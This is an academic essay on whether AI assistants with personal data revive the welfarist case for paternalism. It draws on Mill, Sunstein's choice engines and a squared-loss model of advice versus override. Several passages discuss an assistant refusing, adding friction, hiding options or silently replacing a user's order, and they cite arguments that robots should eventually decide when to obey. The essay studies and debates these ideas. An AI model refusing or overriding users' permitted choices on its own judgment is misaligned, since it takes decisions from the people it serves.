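# Whether better-informed AI systems revive the welfarist case for paternalism

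## The welfarist case for paternalism and the two objections at stake

Paternalism is interfering with or steering a person's choices for their own good, whether or not they consent. Governments do it when they make motorcyclists wear helmets or make workers pay into a pension scheme. Doctors do it when they keep a grim diagnosis from a patient, and so does a husband who hides the sleeping pills from his depressed wife. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether paternalism between adults is ever justified, and economists have taken up the question more recently. Much of the dispute concerns a practical doubt, which is that outsiders tend to misjudge what is good for other people. AI assistants bear on that doubt because an assistant that records months of conversation with its user, and has data on the user's purchases, sleep and heart rate, may hold information about that person that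 no legislator or doctor has.

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets three conditions for a paternalistic act: it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. The definition above is wider, since "steering" also covers milder influences that may not interfere with anybody's liberty, such as putting the fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Much of AI systems' influence on their users' choices is mild in this way, so a narrower definition would exclude much of the subject.

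Philosophers also distinguish soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalists allow interference only to make sure that a choice is voluntary and informed. In the standard example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and will let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist may stop him even if he knows. Weak and strong paternalism differ in a separate way, over whether people's ends can be overruled. Weak paternalists correct only the means people choose to their own ends, for instance by enforcing seatbelt use on drivers who value safety more than convenience. Strong paternalists will also overrule the ends, for instance by requiring a helmet for a rider who values the feel of the wind more than safety.

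### The argument and its premises

The welfarist case for paternalism is the view that such interference is justified when it raises the person's welfare, all costs counted. Set out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. People predictably make choices that defeat their own aims.
2. Some interventions correct those choices and leave the person better off, even after subtracting the costs of intervening.
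3. What counts, in judging an interference with someone for their own good, is whether they end up better off.
4. So those interventions are justified.

In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein give some of the best-known evidence for the first premise. They call it "obviously false" that people always choose in their own best interest. They describe a study in which employees compared the ranges of retirement income they could expect from three unlabelled portfolios: their own, one matching the average of their colleagues' choices, and one matching the median. Only 20 percent preferred their own portfolio to the median one. The study is persuasive because the employees themselves did the judging. Thaler and Sunstein's other example, that 61 percent of Americans were overweight or obese, is weaker, since being overweight reflects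 a mistake only for people who would, on reflection, give up the food for the health.

The second premise rests on cases like automatic enrollment in 401(k) plans, the American workplace savings accounts. When one employer switched from opt-in to opt-out enrollment for new staff, initial participation rose from 49 to 86 percent. Thaler and Sunstein think most of these employees gained, though they grant that some who were short of cash may have lost. They also treat the fact that few people opted out as a sign that people were content. That inference is shaky because inertia, which they offer as a reason defaults work, would keep discontented people enrolled too.

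The harm that the welfarist wants to prevent is what economists call an internality, a cost that a person's choice imposes on their own future self and that they neglect when choosing. Allcott and Sunstein (2015) model it in *Regulating Internalities*. An action has a price *p* and a true value to the person *v*, and a clear-headed person takes it whenever *v* > *p*. A biased person instead acts on *d* = *v* − *b*, where *b* is the size of the bias, and takes the action only if *d* > *p*.

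Suppose a course of preventive care costs $100. It is worth $120 to Ann, but she undervalues the later benefit by $30, so it seems worth only $90 to her and she declines. A $30 subsidy cuts the price to $70, and she accepts. Her neighbour Bill has no bias, and the care is worth only $80 to him. He rightly declines at $100 but accepts at $70, so society spends $100 on something worth $80. A mandate would also make him take the care. Allcott and Sunstein show that when bias varies from person to person, the best uniform subsidy equals the average bias of the people whose decision it tips. Even that subsidy is too weak for the heavily biased and too strong for the unbiased, entirely because the policymaker can't tell people like Ann from people like Bill.

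Their framework does not support interfering with people who have gathered the relevant information, thought about it and actively chosen, but who interpret the evidence differently from the regulator.

### Bans and nudges

The philosopher Sarah Conly gives the boldest defence of the welfarist case in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants shrink their portions, raise compulsory saving and cap personal debt. Her model case is a man about to drink anti-freeze, thinking it is a sports drink. She would grab his arm if he would not listen, and she thinks many ordinary choices are like his in every respect that matters. Warnings and taxes have not stopped people smoking, and nudges, in her view, give "the worst of both worlds" because they manipulate people and still leave them free to harm themselves. The only limit she recognises is a cost-benefit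 test, which counts the resentment of those who have to obey against a law. She wants to help people achieve their own ends, but her examples focus heavily on health, and the review of *Against Autonomy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists people who knowingly put something else first, such as cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to stay fertile and athletes who take risky drugs to win. A law that helps most people achieve their own ends will hinder people like these.

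Thaler and Sunstein propose libertarian paternalism, which steers people towards what is good for them while leaving every option open. They argue that some steering is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager has to put the food in some order, the order affects what people take, and nobody would recommend arranging it at random or so as to make the customers obese. Steering also does not require coercion, since a customer who wants the dessert can still walk over and get it. One purpose of the freedom to opt out is to protect people from the planner's mistakes. Sunstein described government error as "a strong reason for respecting freedom of choice" in a post reproduced on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In *Back to Mill?*, Sunstein (2020) later defended a working presumption in favour of people's choices so long as they are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. He has since applied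 the idea to AI systems that he calls choice engines.

### Mill's two objections

Both objections come from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use power over an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is never reason enough. Two of his several reasons for this concern what outsiders can get right.

The fallibility objection is that the paternalist will often be wrong about what is good for the person. Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in private conduct was that, when the public does interfere, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". He thought this was partly because a majority that legislates about other people's habits mostly consults its own tastes, as the Puritans did when they suppressed music, dancing and the theatre. Moreover, nobody else has nearly as much at stake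 in how a person's life goes as that person does.

The knowledge objection is that outsiders know less about a person's circumstances, tastes and aims than the person does. Mill wrote that on these matters the most ordinary man or woman has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's. An outsider has to work from general presumptions, which may be false or, even if true, may not fit the particular case.

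The two objections can apply separately. A doctor may know a patient's whole history, including that he would prefer five good years to fifteen careful ones, and still press the careful regime on him because she values long life above everything. She has the facts but judges badly, so more information would not correct her mistake. A sensible aunt may urge her nephew to take a secure job, which would be good advice for nearly anyone, because she doesn't know that he has ample savings and dreads office work. More information would correct her mistake.

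The psychological evidence for the welfarist's first premise weakens Mill's position less than it may seem to. As the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, Mill said that people care most about their own well-being and know their own feelings and circumstances best, not that they are the best judges of their own interests. He may have assumed that they also choose good means to their ends, and Conly is right that the evidence is against that assumption. But people who are bad at choosing means can still know things about their own lives that any helper would need to know.

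The force of both objections depends on who the paternalist is. In *The Storrs Lectures*, Sunstein (2013) notes that officials may overlook differences between people, bend to interest groups and make the same errors as everybody else. He regards such welfare-based objections as the strongest against paternalism, but says they rest on empirical assumptions that may not hold in a given setting. A paternalist with better judgment or better information would face weaker versions of them.

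The complaint that paternalism is disrespectful does not weaken in this way. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) distinguishes the practical argument that allowing paternalism does more harm than good in the long run from the appeal to a right of autonomy that paternalism violates whatever its consequences. In Bill Glod's everyday version of the complaint, overruling an adult for their own good means treating them as a child and claiming an authority over them that one equal does not have over another. Even a paternalist who never made a mistake would have to answer this. Conly replies that it is not disrespectful to estimate someone's abilities accurately and act on the estimate. The two sorts of objection do overlap if deciding for oneself is part of what makes a life go well, as Mill also believed, because then even a perfectly chosen interference reduces the person's welfare in one respect.

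### What "better informed" means for an AI assistant

An assistant can be better informed than an official. It may keep a memory across conversations, so that what a user said about his marriage in October is available in March. It may receive data from sensors and accounts, such as steps, sleep, card payments and grocery orders. It may also infer missing facts from many other users with similar data.

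Memory and sensor data provide facts about the individual, but inference from similar users is still a general presumption in Mill's sense. It covers a much narrower class than "adults" or "smokers", yet it can fail for an unusual member of that class just as a law can. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, describes how an AI health app would combine these sources. The app compares the user's tracked data with a general database on human health, uses information about sufficiently similar people to compute which behaviour would benefit the user, and then picks a way of influencing the user from data on which motivation strategies succeed. A system could have plenty of information about what moves a person, which this last step uses, and still have little about what is good for them.

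### A scale of AI paternalism

AI paternalism occurs when an AI system steers, slows, refuses or replaces a user's choice for the user's own good. It comes in degrees. For example, if a man whose doctor has told him to cut down on salt asks his AI assistant to order his usual ramen, the assistant could suggest another dish, delay the order, refuse to place it, or order something else instead.

| Step | What the assistant does |
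|---|---|
| Informing | Mentions how much salt the ramen contains |
| Ordering options | Lists the low-salt dishes first and the ramen last |
| Setting a default | Puts a low-salt soup in the basket, which he can swap for the ramen |
| Adding friction | Makes him wait ten minutes and then confirm the ramen |
| Refusing | Declines to order the ramen, so that he has to phone the restaurant himself |
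| Acting without asking | Orders the soup in place of the ramen |

The steps range from leaving the choice with him to taking it away. A later step is not always more wrong than an earlier one, because he can see and resent an open refusal but may never notice how the assistant ordered the list.

Writers disagree about whether "paternalism" is the right word for the lower steps. Thaler and Sunstein call a policy paternalistic if it aims to influence people's choices in a way that makes them better off, so even the remark about salt would qualify. Dworkin rejects this definition in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, arguing that a warning on a cigarette packet interferes with nobody's liberty or autonomy and that "benevolence" would describe it just as well.

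Kühler gives a reason to apply the word to the middle of the scale. An app shapes a decision by making some suggestions enticing and leaving others out, and a user who does not know about the filter has no reason to look elsewhere. His example is an app that detects a probable food intolerance and removes the ingredient from its recipes without telling the user. Whether the word applies in the ramen case then depends on whether the man can tell what has happened. He can choose the ramen roughly as easily as before if it is at the bottom of the list, but he may not be able to if it is left out.

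It is less controversial to call friction paternalism, though Thaler and Sunstein still count mild friction as libertarian. They would let a cafeteria move the desserts to a separate counter, provided the counter is easy to find. Refusal is harder to classify. The man has lost a helper but can still buy the soup or the noodles. He is rather like the child in one of Dworkin's puzzle cases, who had no legal claim to the money that the father left in a sibling's care. But if the assistant controls the man's only practical way of ordering, refusing to help him amounts to stopping him.

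Hardly anyone would dispute that the intervention at the top of the scale is paternalistic, unless the man had agreed to the substitution. Kühler doubts that installing an app settles whether the user has consented. He compares it to letting a friend influence your everyday decisions. You could still object if you found out that the friend had hidden good options from you because he thought they wouldn't benefit you. The comparison is a much stronger objection to concealed influence than to open influence. If the man had said that morning, "don't let me order anything salty tonight", even swapping his soup would be a service he had asked for.

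Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires a belief about the person's good, which raises the question of whether software can be a paternalist. Kühler concedes that AI systems have no intentions and no concept of the good, and loosens the definition so that goal-directed behaviour is enough. He concludes that the system itself is the paternalizing party, much as an older child is when parents leave that child in charge of a younger one. But he also says that the programmers fix the app's notion of health in advance. On his account, then, the facts about the user come from the system's data, but the programmers set the standard for what is good for the user.

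## The argument that personal knowledge removes the objections

Sunstein thinks AI could weaken Mill's knowledge objection enough to change what welfarists should recommend. He introduced the idea in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and developed it for pensions and cars in *Brave New World?* (2024). In *Liberal AI* (2026) he presents the idea as compatible with the liberalism of Mill and of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals and that no central planner can collect it.

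### Sunstein's argument step by step

Taken together, the three papers give roughly this argument:

1. People's better knowledge of their own lives is an important reason to let them choose for themselves.
2. People still choose badly in predictable ways, because they lack information about their options or have behavioural biases.
3. Laws and labels that treat everyone alike help some of these people, miss others, and burden people who were choosing well.
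4. An AI system with data about one person can work out whether that person needs help and which option would suit them.
5. So AI can raise welfare more than uniform rules do, and it can leave people free to ignore its recommendation.

Mill's case for liberty rests only partly on the premise about knowledge, as Sunstein recognises. In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord quotes Sunstein's remark that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic". McCord objects that Sunstein then uses only the epistemic argument and leaves out Mill's view that people develop their judgment by exercising it. The omission limits what Sunstein's argument can establish, but does not refute it.

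Sunstein's longest example is buying a car, and the evidence that people err there is mixed. He cites a study by Gillingham and colleagues in which buyers would pay only 16 to 39 cents more for a car to save a dollar in future fuel costs. He reads this as present bias, the tendency to neglect later costs and benefits, and points out that AI need not share it. But he also cites studies in which buyers adjusted their choice of car when petrol prices changed, which suggests that they do pay attention to fuel costs.

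Sunstein has better support for the complaint about uniform measures. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it, though the labels are meant largely for the second group. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same fault, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. Home energy reports save households money on average, yet some households would pay to stop receiving them. A measure can therefore change average behaviour in the intended direction and still leave people worse off overall. Sunstein's remedy is to target the people who would benefit.

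A choice engine asks people for some facts about themselves and recommends one option or a short list. A car buyer might see three models labelled Good, Better and Best, or a single one described as best for her, and could click to see the rest. An employer's engine might enrol each worker in the pension plan most likely to suit someone in that worker's position. Sunstein admits that finding the right plan for, say, a cautious fifty-year-old with two children may be very hard, but he thinks an engine could at least rule out many of the wrong ones. That modest claim is probably the most secure part of his case, and it requires little personal knowledge, since a plan with high fees and no compensating advantage is bad for nearly everybody.

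Sunstein's demonstrations have a similar limitation. In 2024 he told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and asked which breed to get. He found the answer excellent because the list almost perfectly matched his tastes. But all the system's information about him came from his own message. The exchange is good evidence that a language model has useful information about dogs, and nobody disputes that AI can be better informed than most people about breeds, fuel costs or fund fees. To answer Mill, a system would have to infer something about what suits a user that the user had not told it, and perhaps had not noticed. Long conversation histories and sensor data might make that possible, but his examples don't test it.

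### His reservations, and why he keeps the opt-out

Sunstein lists several ways choice engines could fail. They might rely on crude cues such as age and income, and so repeat the flaws of uniform rules. They might have biases, including ones that people don't have and nobody can anticipate. Their designers might want users' money or time, and exploit biases they could have corrected. To illustrate this danger, he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it gave ten techniques, such as showing buyers an even more expensive car first and stressing that only a few are left. He wants consumer law to cover this sort of deception and manipulation, and suggests legal restrictions on hidden fees and on "dominated" options, which are worse than an available alternative in every respect.

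His engines vary in how paternalistic they are. A moderately paternalistic one might ask "are you sure?" or require several extra clicks before a worker could pick a high-fee plan, and a highly paternalistic one might forbid the plan. He generally prefers engines that let people refuse, mainly because people care about different things. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, a post on his Substack, he writes that people who reject a nudge "may well have good or legitimate reasons for doing so". In *Liberal AI* he also appeals to autonomy and dignity. But he thinks strong evidence can override the presumption in favour of free choice, and he accepts compulsory seatbelts and social security.

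Sunstein offers personalization as the answer to differences between people, but those differences are also his main reason for keeping the opt-out. If personalization worked perfectly, the system would already account for whatever was unusual about a person, so differences between people would no longer be a reason to let them refuse. The opt-out would then have to rest on the chance that the system is biased or its owner self-interested, or on a concern for autonomy that doesn't depend on welfare.

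### A simple model of the loss

Suppose the decision is what percentage of their retirement savings people should hold in shares. Each person has a best percentage, and the loss from any other choice is the square of its distance from that percentage. Missing by 10 points therefore causes four times the loss of missing by 5. Let *V* be the variance of the best percentage across people. If people's best percentages typically lie about 10 points from the average, *V* is about 100.

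Now suppose an adviser sets one percentage for everyone, and sets it *b* points too high because of some systematic bias. (This *b* belongs to the adviser. In Allcott and Sunstein's model the letter stood for the chooser's bias.) Each person's error has two parts, their own distance from the average and the adviser's *b*. When the errors are squared and averaged, the cross-term disappears because distances from the average sum to zero, which leaves

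uniform rule: loss = *V* + *b*²

A personalized adviser predicts each person's best percentage from data. Let *r* be the correlation between the true optimum and the AI's best linear estimate of it, which is the weighted sum of the data that has the smallest average squared error. Such an estimate accounts for a share *r*² of the variance, so

personalized advice, followed exactly: loss = *V*(1 − *r*²) + *b*²

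Suppose also that people who choose alone have an average loss of 60, so they typically miss by a little under 8 points.

| Who decides | Correlation *r* | Bias *b* | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose alone | – | – | 60 |
| One rule for everyone | – | 0 | 100 |
| AI | 0.2 | 0 | 96 |
| AI | 0.8 | 0 | 36 |
| AI | 0.8 | 5 | 61 |
| AI | 1 | 8 | 64 |

The uniform rule does worse than people's own choices even though it has no bias, which is Mill's point about general presumptions. Weak personalization hardly helps, because a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 percent of the variance. With no bias, the AI does as well as people's own choices when 100(1 − *r*²) = 60, or when *r* is about 0.63. At 0.8 it does much better, so Sunstein's argument can work. But a bias of 5 points, half the typical distance between a person's optimum and the average, would cancel that gain.

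The last row counts most against the claim that knowledge removes the objections. An adviser who has perfect information about everyone but steers them all 8 points too high does more harm than leaving them alone. Information shrinks *V*(1 − *r*²) but does not change *b*². These two terms correspond fairly well to Mill's two objections. The first reflects an outsider's ignorance of the individual, and the second reflects misjudgment like that of the doctor who overrates long life.

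Sunstein's reservations fit the model too. Crude cues lower *r*. An AI system's own biases raise *b*, and so do designers with something to sell. In practice, better information could even raise *b*, because the techniques in the car seller's guide would work better if the seller knew the buyer's weak points.

Personalization may also make a bias harder to detect than it would be in a uniform rule, which is visible to everyone who lives under it. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, objects that if one shopper sees a warning about sugar and another doesn't, they lack the shared experience they would need to challenge the policy together. In the extreme case, he suggests, everyone would get only a generic notice that their AI may contain nudges in the public interest, which would be about as useful as a cookie banner. Auditors with access to many users' recommendations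 could still find a common bias, but a user comparing recommendations with a friend probably couldn't.

### Which assumptions matter most

Some of the model's simplifications are fairly harmless. Squaring the distances makes large errors count heavily, but a different penalty would move the break-even point without changing the roles of *r* and *b*. The bias also need not be the same for everyone. If an assistant steered half its users 5 points too high and the other half 5 points too low, for reasons unrelated to their needs, its average bias would be zero, but the steering would still add 25 to the loss.

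The model also leaves out any harm from interference itself. If users resent an AI that decides for them, a welfarist has to count that resentment as a loss of welfare, as Conly agrees. With *r* at 0.8 and no bias, the AI's choices are better than people's own by 24, so harm from interference above 24 would outweigh the gain.

More importantly, *r* describes a *best* linear estimate, which stays close to the population average when the data are not very informative. If the AI's guesses instead vary across people as much as the true optima do, as though it had no uncertainty, and there is no average bias, the loss becomes 2*V*(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.8 that is 40, only slightly worse than before, but at *r* = 0.2 it is 160, far worse than giving everybody the same advice. This overconfident personalization beats an unbiased uniform rule only when *r* is above 0.5, and beats people's own choices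 only when *r* is above 0.7. So a system that has little information about its users but still varies its advice widely between them may do more harm than one that gives everyone the same advice.

The most important assumption is that *r* measures closeness to what is best for the person. Researchers can measure how well AI predicts people's answers or purchases, but an AI trained on someone's past choices will learn their mistakes along with their tastes. A system that perfectly predicted the choices of a present-biased saver would recommend saving too little, and its predictive accuracy would not be evidence that it could improve on the saver's judgment. The loss of 60 raises the same problem, because nobody can calculate how badly people choose without an independent way of finding what is best for them.

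### Why advice can beat override

So far the AI's answer has simply replaced the user's. But the user's own choice, with its loss of 60, also contains information about the optimum, and override throws that information away. Suppose the AI has an *r* of 0.8 and no bias, and that the user's errors are unbiased and independent of both the AI's errors and the optimum. The best combination then weights each estimate by the inverse of its loss, which gives the AI's figure five eighths of the weight and the user's three eighths. The resulting loss is

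(60 × 36) / (60 + 36) = 22.5

This is much better than the AI's 36 or the user's 60. The improvement comes from errors that partly cancel, as when the user is 6 points too high and the AI is 4 too low.

Users don't have to find the ideal weights. With these numbers, anyone who moves a quarter of the way or more from their own figure to the AI's does at least as well as they would under override. Advice also limits the damage from a biased adviser. If the AI has a bias of 5, override produces a loss of 61, but a user who still moves five eighths of the way has a loss of about 32, which is also lower than if they ignored the AI.

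A welfarist may object that the calculation assumes unbiased users, whereas the case for paternalism began from the premise that people err systematically. But the combined loss stays at 22.5 even when part of the user's 60 comes from a constant bias, provided the AI has no bias and the errors are otherwise independent. The loss rises when both are biased in the same direction. If each is 5 points too high, with the user's total loss still 60, moving five eighths of the way toward the AI's estimate gives a loss of about 44. Correlated errors also raise the loss. With a correlation of 0.5, even the best weighting gives about 33, only slightly better than the AI's 36, and an AI that learned its user's habits from the user's own choices might well have errors of this kind.

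People may also misjudge how much weight to give an AI's advice. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) paid laboratory subjects to make decisions about risk, delayed payments, sharing and strategic games, and then to predict what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose for a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to the subjects' average choice than to the model's choice. Individual subjects also tended to expect the model to choose as they had, and those with more experience of AI predicted no better. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models, which may behave more as people expect. Mistakes that come from people expecting a model to choose as they would are more likely to last, since people with different tastes can't all be right about what one model will do with the same prompt.

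He and colleagues also show, with a squared-loss model much like the one above, how this misperception can lead people to delegate too much. An AI might give everyone the average answer while users believe it will come halfway towards their own needs. A woman whose optimum is 9 points from the average then expects to lose about 20 by delegating, but will lose 81. She would have lost 60 by choosing for herself, so she delegates and is worse off. A man whose optimum is 20 points from the average expects to lose 100, so he sensibly keeps the decision. An opt-out therefore protects people with very unusual needs better than people with slightly unusual ones, who don't notice that the advice doesn't fit.

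### Coercion or only advice

The arithmetic does not by itself rule out coercion. A system that asked for the user's opinion, combined it with its own estimate in the best proportions, and then imposed the result would also have a loss of 22.5. Advice does better than an override that ignores the user because it draws on both the user's information and the system's, which leaves open whether the user should also have the last word.

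Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give the formal case against always leaving the final decision to the user. In their model, a human gives a robot a series of orders. She knows what she wants but chooses orders with some randomness, so she is more likely, but not certain, to give the better ones. The robot treats each order as evidence about her preferences, then takes the action that best fits its estimate of them. If its model of her is right, a robot that uses the best estimate does better on average than one that always obeys, unless she is perfectly rational, in which case the two do equally well. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for her. The more random her orders are, the larger the eventual gain over obedience, but the longer the robot takes to learn.

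This result depends heavily on the robot's model of the human. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out some of the features the human cared about could do worse than one that always obeyed. It also obeyed less often than it should have, because it misread orders that reflected the missing features. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm, and made the robot more obedient. In one version, the robot follows the first ten orders whatever they are, and keeps obeying if its model can't account for them. That rule is reasonable for an AI assistant too, since a request that looks foolish may be the first sign of something missing from its data. The nephew with the cautious aunt would look irrational to a system with no record of his savings or his dread of office work. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow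 an order, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

Welfarists who favour coercion still have a case when people ignore good advice. A saver who disregards the AI has a loss of 60, which override could have reduced to 36. The worse someone's own choices are, the more closely they have to follow the advice for it to outperform override. Someone whose choices lead to a loss of 400, for instance, would have to move more than four fifths of the way towards an unbiased AI's answer. Some decisions also allow no compromise between a person's own choice and the advice. Conly's man with the anti-freeze either drinks it or doesn't, and the advice doesn't help him if he ignores it.

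Cases like his need little personal knowledge, however, because drinking anti-freeze is good for hardly anyone. In the model, *V* is small in such cases. If it were 4, a uniform rule with no bias would produce a loss of only 4, compared with 60 when people choose for themselves, and a legislator could write that rule without an AI system or any data about individuals. This fits Sunstein's comparison of coercion, nudges and leaving people alone in *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026). He finds the welfarist argument for coercion stronger when all or most people err, and sees advantages in nudges when people differ.

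The case for fuel economy standards depends largely on whether buyers' choices reflect errors or tastes. Sunstein considers such standards at least plausible as protection for buyers who neglect running costs. He reports Obama administration estimates that put the benefits at $633 billion, including $529 billion that drivers would save on fuel. Those savings justify a mandate only if buyers who chose less efficient cars were making a mistake. If they knowingly preferred a bigger or faster car, the mandate imposed a loss on them that may not have been counted in the estimate. Sunstein calls mandates crude for this reason, and suggests that choice engines might be a better alternative or might help buyers choose among the cars that a mandate allows.

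AI's personal knowledge would add most where people differ widely, as they do over cars, careers and medical treatment. In those decisions the user is also most likely to know something the system doesn't, so the argument supports advice better than coercion. To justify coercion there, a welfarist would have to show that the system has little bias and takes proper account of what users tell it, and that users would otherwise reject advice they should have followed. Koralus asks who would buy an agent that confronted them with gruesome warnings they disliked, unless no other kind were allowed. A few people might, to bind themselves in advance, but because they had consented, the warnings would not be paternalism in the sense used here. For everyone else, somebody other than the user would have to control the AI, and the size of *b* would depend on that controller's aims and judgment.

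## Philosophical objections that better knowledge does not answer

If an AI assistant had every fact about its user, and the company running it wanted only what is good for her, Mill's objection that outsiders know too little about a person's interests would no longer apply. Critics would still object that somebody has to decide which of her choices are mistakes, that she will lose the ability to judge if she keeps deferring to the assistant, and that some of the knowledge behind a good choice doesn't exist until she chooses.

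### Biases and tastes

Brendan McCord's essay for the Cosmos Institute opens with a person who eats well until about ten at night and then loses control. We can call her Nora. Her AI has her grocery orders, her sleep data and two years of conversation. It correctly predicts that she will eat half a tub of ice cream tonight, enjoy it, sleep badly, and say on Sunday morning that she wants to stop. Neither the data nor the correct prediction settles whether eating the ice cream is a mistake. Nora may be showing present bias, or she may like ice cream enough to accept a bad night and merely wish on Sundays that it didn't disturb her sleep.

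Sunstein wants choice engines to steer people towards what they would choose if they had adequate information and no behavioural biases. McCord argues that the engine necessarily defines this ideal chooser. That goes too far, since a designer, a regulator or Nora herself could set the standard. But somebody has to set it, and more data about Nora doesn't determine what it should be. In the savings model, an AI that systematically mistakes tastes for biases has a large *b*.

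Economists have the same difficulty with what Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call preference purification. This means treating a person's inconsistent choices as errors and trying to work out what the person would have chosen without the errors. One of their examples is close to Nora's case. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of day someone chooses is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so the choices look irrational. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the hungry workers overrated the Mars bars or the full ones underrated them. Nora, likewise,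 may be hungry at ten at night and full when she regrets it.

Even perfect reasoning might not determine what a person would choose. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on the cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If his values don't settle how to weigh health against enjoyment, he can take whichever is more prominent without making an error in reasoning. In that case, there is no single option that Joe would choose if he made no errors. Anyone who thinks there is always a correct way to weigh health against pleasure will reject this argument. But Infante and colleagues know of no reason to believe that, and anyone who wants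 to steer Joe on that basis needs one.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification in terms of structural rationality, roughly coherence among a person's attitudes, so it does not assume a perfectly rational agent inside everyone. Coherence is a more modest standard, but Nora could achieve it by giving up either the ice cream or her Sunday resolutions.

Sunstein (2021) gives these puzzles little weight. In *'Come on, man!' On errors, choice, and Hayekian behavioral economics*, he points out that many errors can be identified without a theory of ideal choosers, as when someone buys an apple thinking it is an orange. For harder cases, he suggests looking at what people choose when they are consistent, informed, choosing actively, free of biases such as present bias, and attentive to everything relevant. Nora is informed and chooses actively, but she isn't consistent, which was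 the original problem. Nor can we test whether she is free of present bias without first deciding which of her choices show it.

A more promising approach is to ask Nora. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, finds two meanings in Thaler and Sunstein's promise to make people better off "as judged by themselves". The judge may be a hypothetical version of the person who makes no errors, whose verdict a planner has to guess, or the actual person, who admits to weakness of will. Thaler's dinner guests, for example, immediately thanked him when he took away a bowl of cashews. If Nora says while eating ice cream that she wishes she weren't, the AI can call it a mistake by her own standard. It has much less evidence for that if she says so only on Sundays.

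Sunstein (2017) replies in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that many people admit to weakness of will. He asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 percent agreed. The question probably encouraged agreement, because it began with the statement that many people believe they have such an issue. Most of those who agreed did so only "somewhat". Even sincere agreement doesn't show which of their choices people regard as lapses.

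Sunstein's best reply is that his criterion is welfare, so he can ask directly whether Nora is better off with the ice cream, without relying on her true preference. He writes that respect for choices matters mostly because it usually promotes welfare. But somebody still has to weigh her pleasure against her sleep, and two welfarists with all the same facts could disagree. A careful welfarist would steer confidently only where a choice is a mistake on any plausible standard. Late-night ice cream usually isn't such a mistake, but paying more than necessary for identical electricity is, and even Infante and colleagues think it reasonable to treat that as an error.

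### Judgment that develops with use

In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that people's mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who does a thing because it is the custom gets no practice in working out what is best. This argument is about how choosing affects the chooser, so it would apply even if an adviser were always right.

McCord argues against Sunstein by imagining a woman who buys the car her choice engine recommends. It may be better than the car she would have picked, but she hasn't weighed the tradeoffs or asked herself what matters to her in a car. Doing this once is harmless, but McCord expects her judgment to deteriorate if she does it with every significant choice for ten years. She could still opt out, but she would have little basis for deciding when to.

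McCord describes the loss by distinguishing agency, the capacity to get what you want, from autonomy, which is determining what to want through your own judgment. A choice engine can increase the woman's agency while reducing her autonomy, because she gets better cars but the engine now sets the standard for "better" instead of her. McCord thinks Sunstein misses this because Sunstein asks only whether an intervention improves welfare and leaves people free to choose otherwise.

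McCord also argues that deference is self-reinforcing. The more the engine outperforms a person, the more reason she has to defer to it. Deferring deprives her of practice, so her judgment gets worse and the engine's lead grows even if the engine never improves. In the savings model, a person who loses 60 by choosing alone gains 24 by deferring to an AI with a loss of 36. If lack of practice raises her own loss to 100, she gains 64 by deferring to the same AI. McCord objects that Sunstein's framework would count deference as a success at every point in this process.

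A welfarist can answer that weakened judgment is a loss of welfare like any other and belongs in the total. If she neglects that loss when she defers, it is even an internality. Counting it can change whether she should defer. Suppose she makes one such decision a year, starting with a loss of 60, and practice reduces her loss by 5 each time. In each of the first five years, she would do better to defer. Over eleven years, though, her own choices produce a total loss of 385, and the AI's produce 396. An engine that compared the two one decision at a time would recommend deferring every year, because without practice she would never become better than it.

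So welfarists can accommodate the formation argument, but they have to judge an assistant by its effect over years, whereas Sunstein's examples of cars and pension plans each involve a single decision. They also need to find out how fast judgment decays. McCord's evidence comes mostly from students and programmers who used AI for their work, and judgment about one's own life may decay faster, slower or not at all.

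Another reply is that people already let doctors and mechanics decide things for them. At a 2025 Oxford seminar, summarised in the Accelerator Fellowship Programme's *Second-order agency*, Sunstein argued that people also exercise agency when they decide whether to choose. Someone who leaves the brake pads to her mechanic may have better uses for her attention, and an institution that forced her to pick them herself would be paternalistic too. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) says that whether to choose or delegate depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how much harm errors would do.

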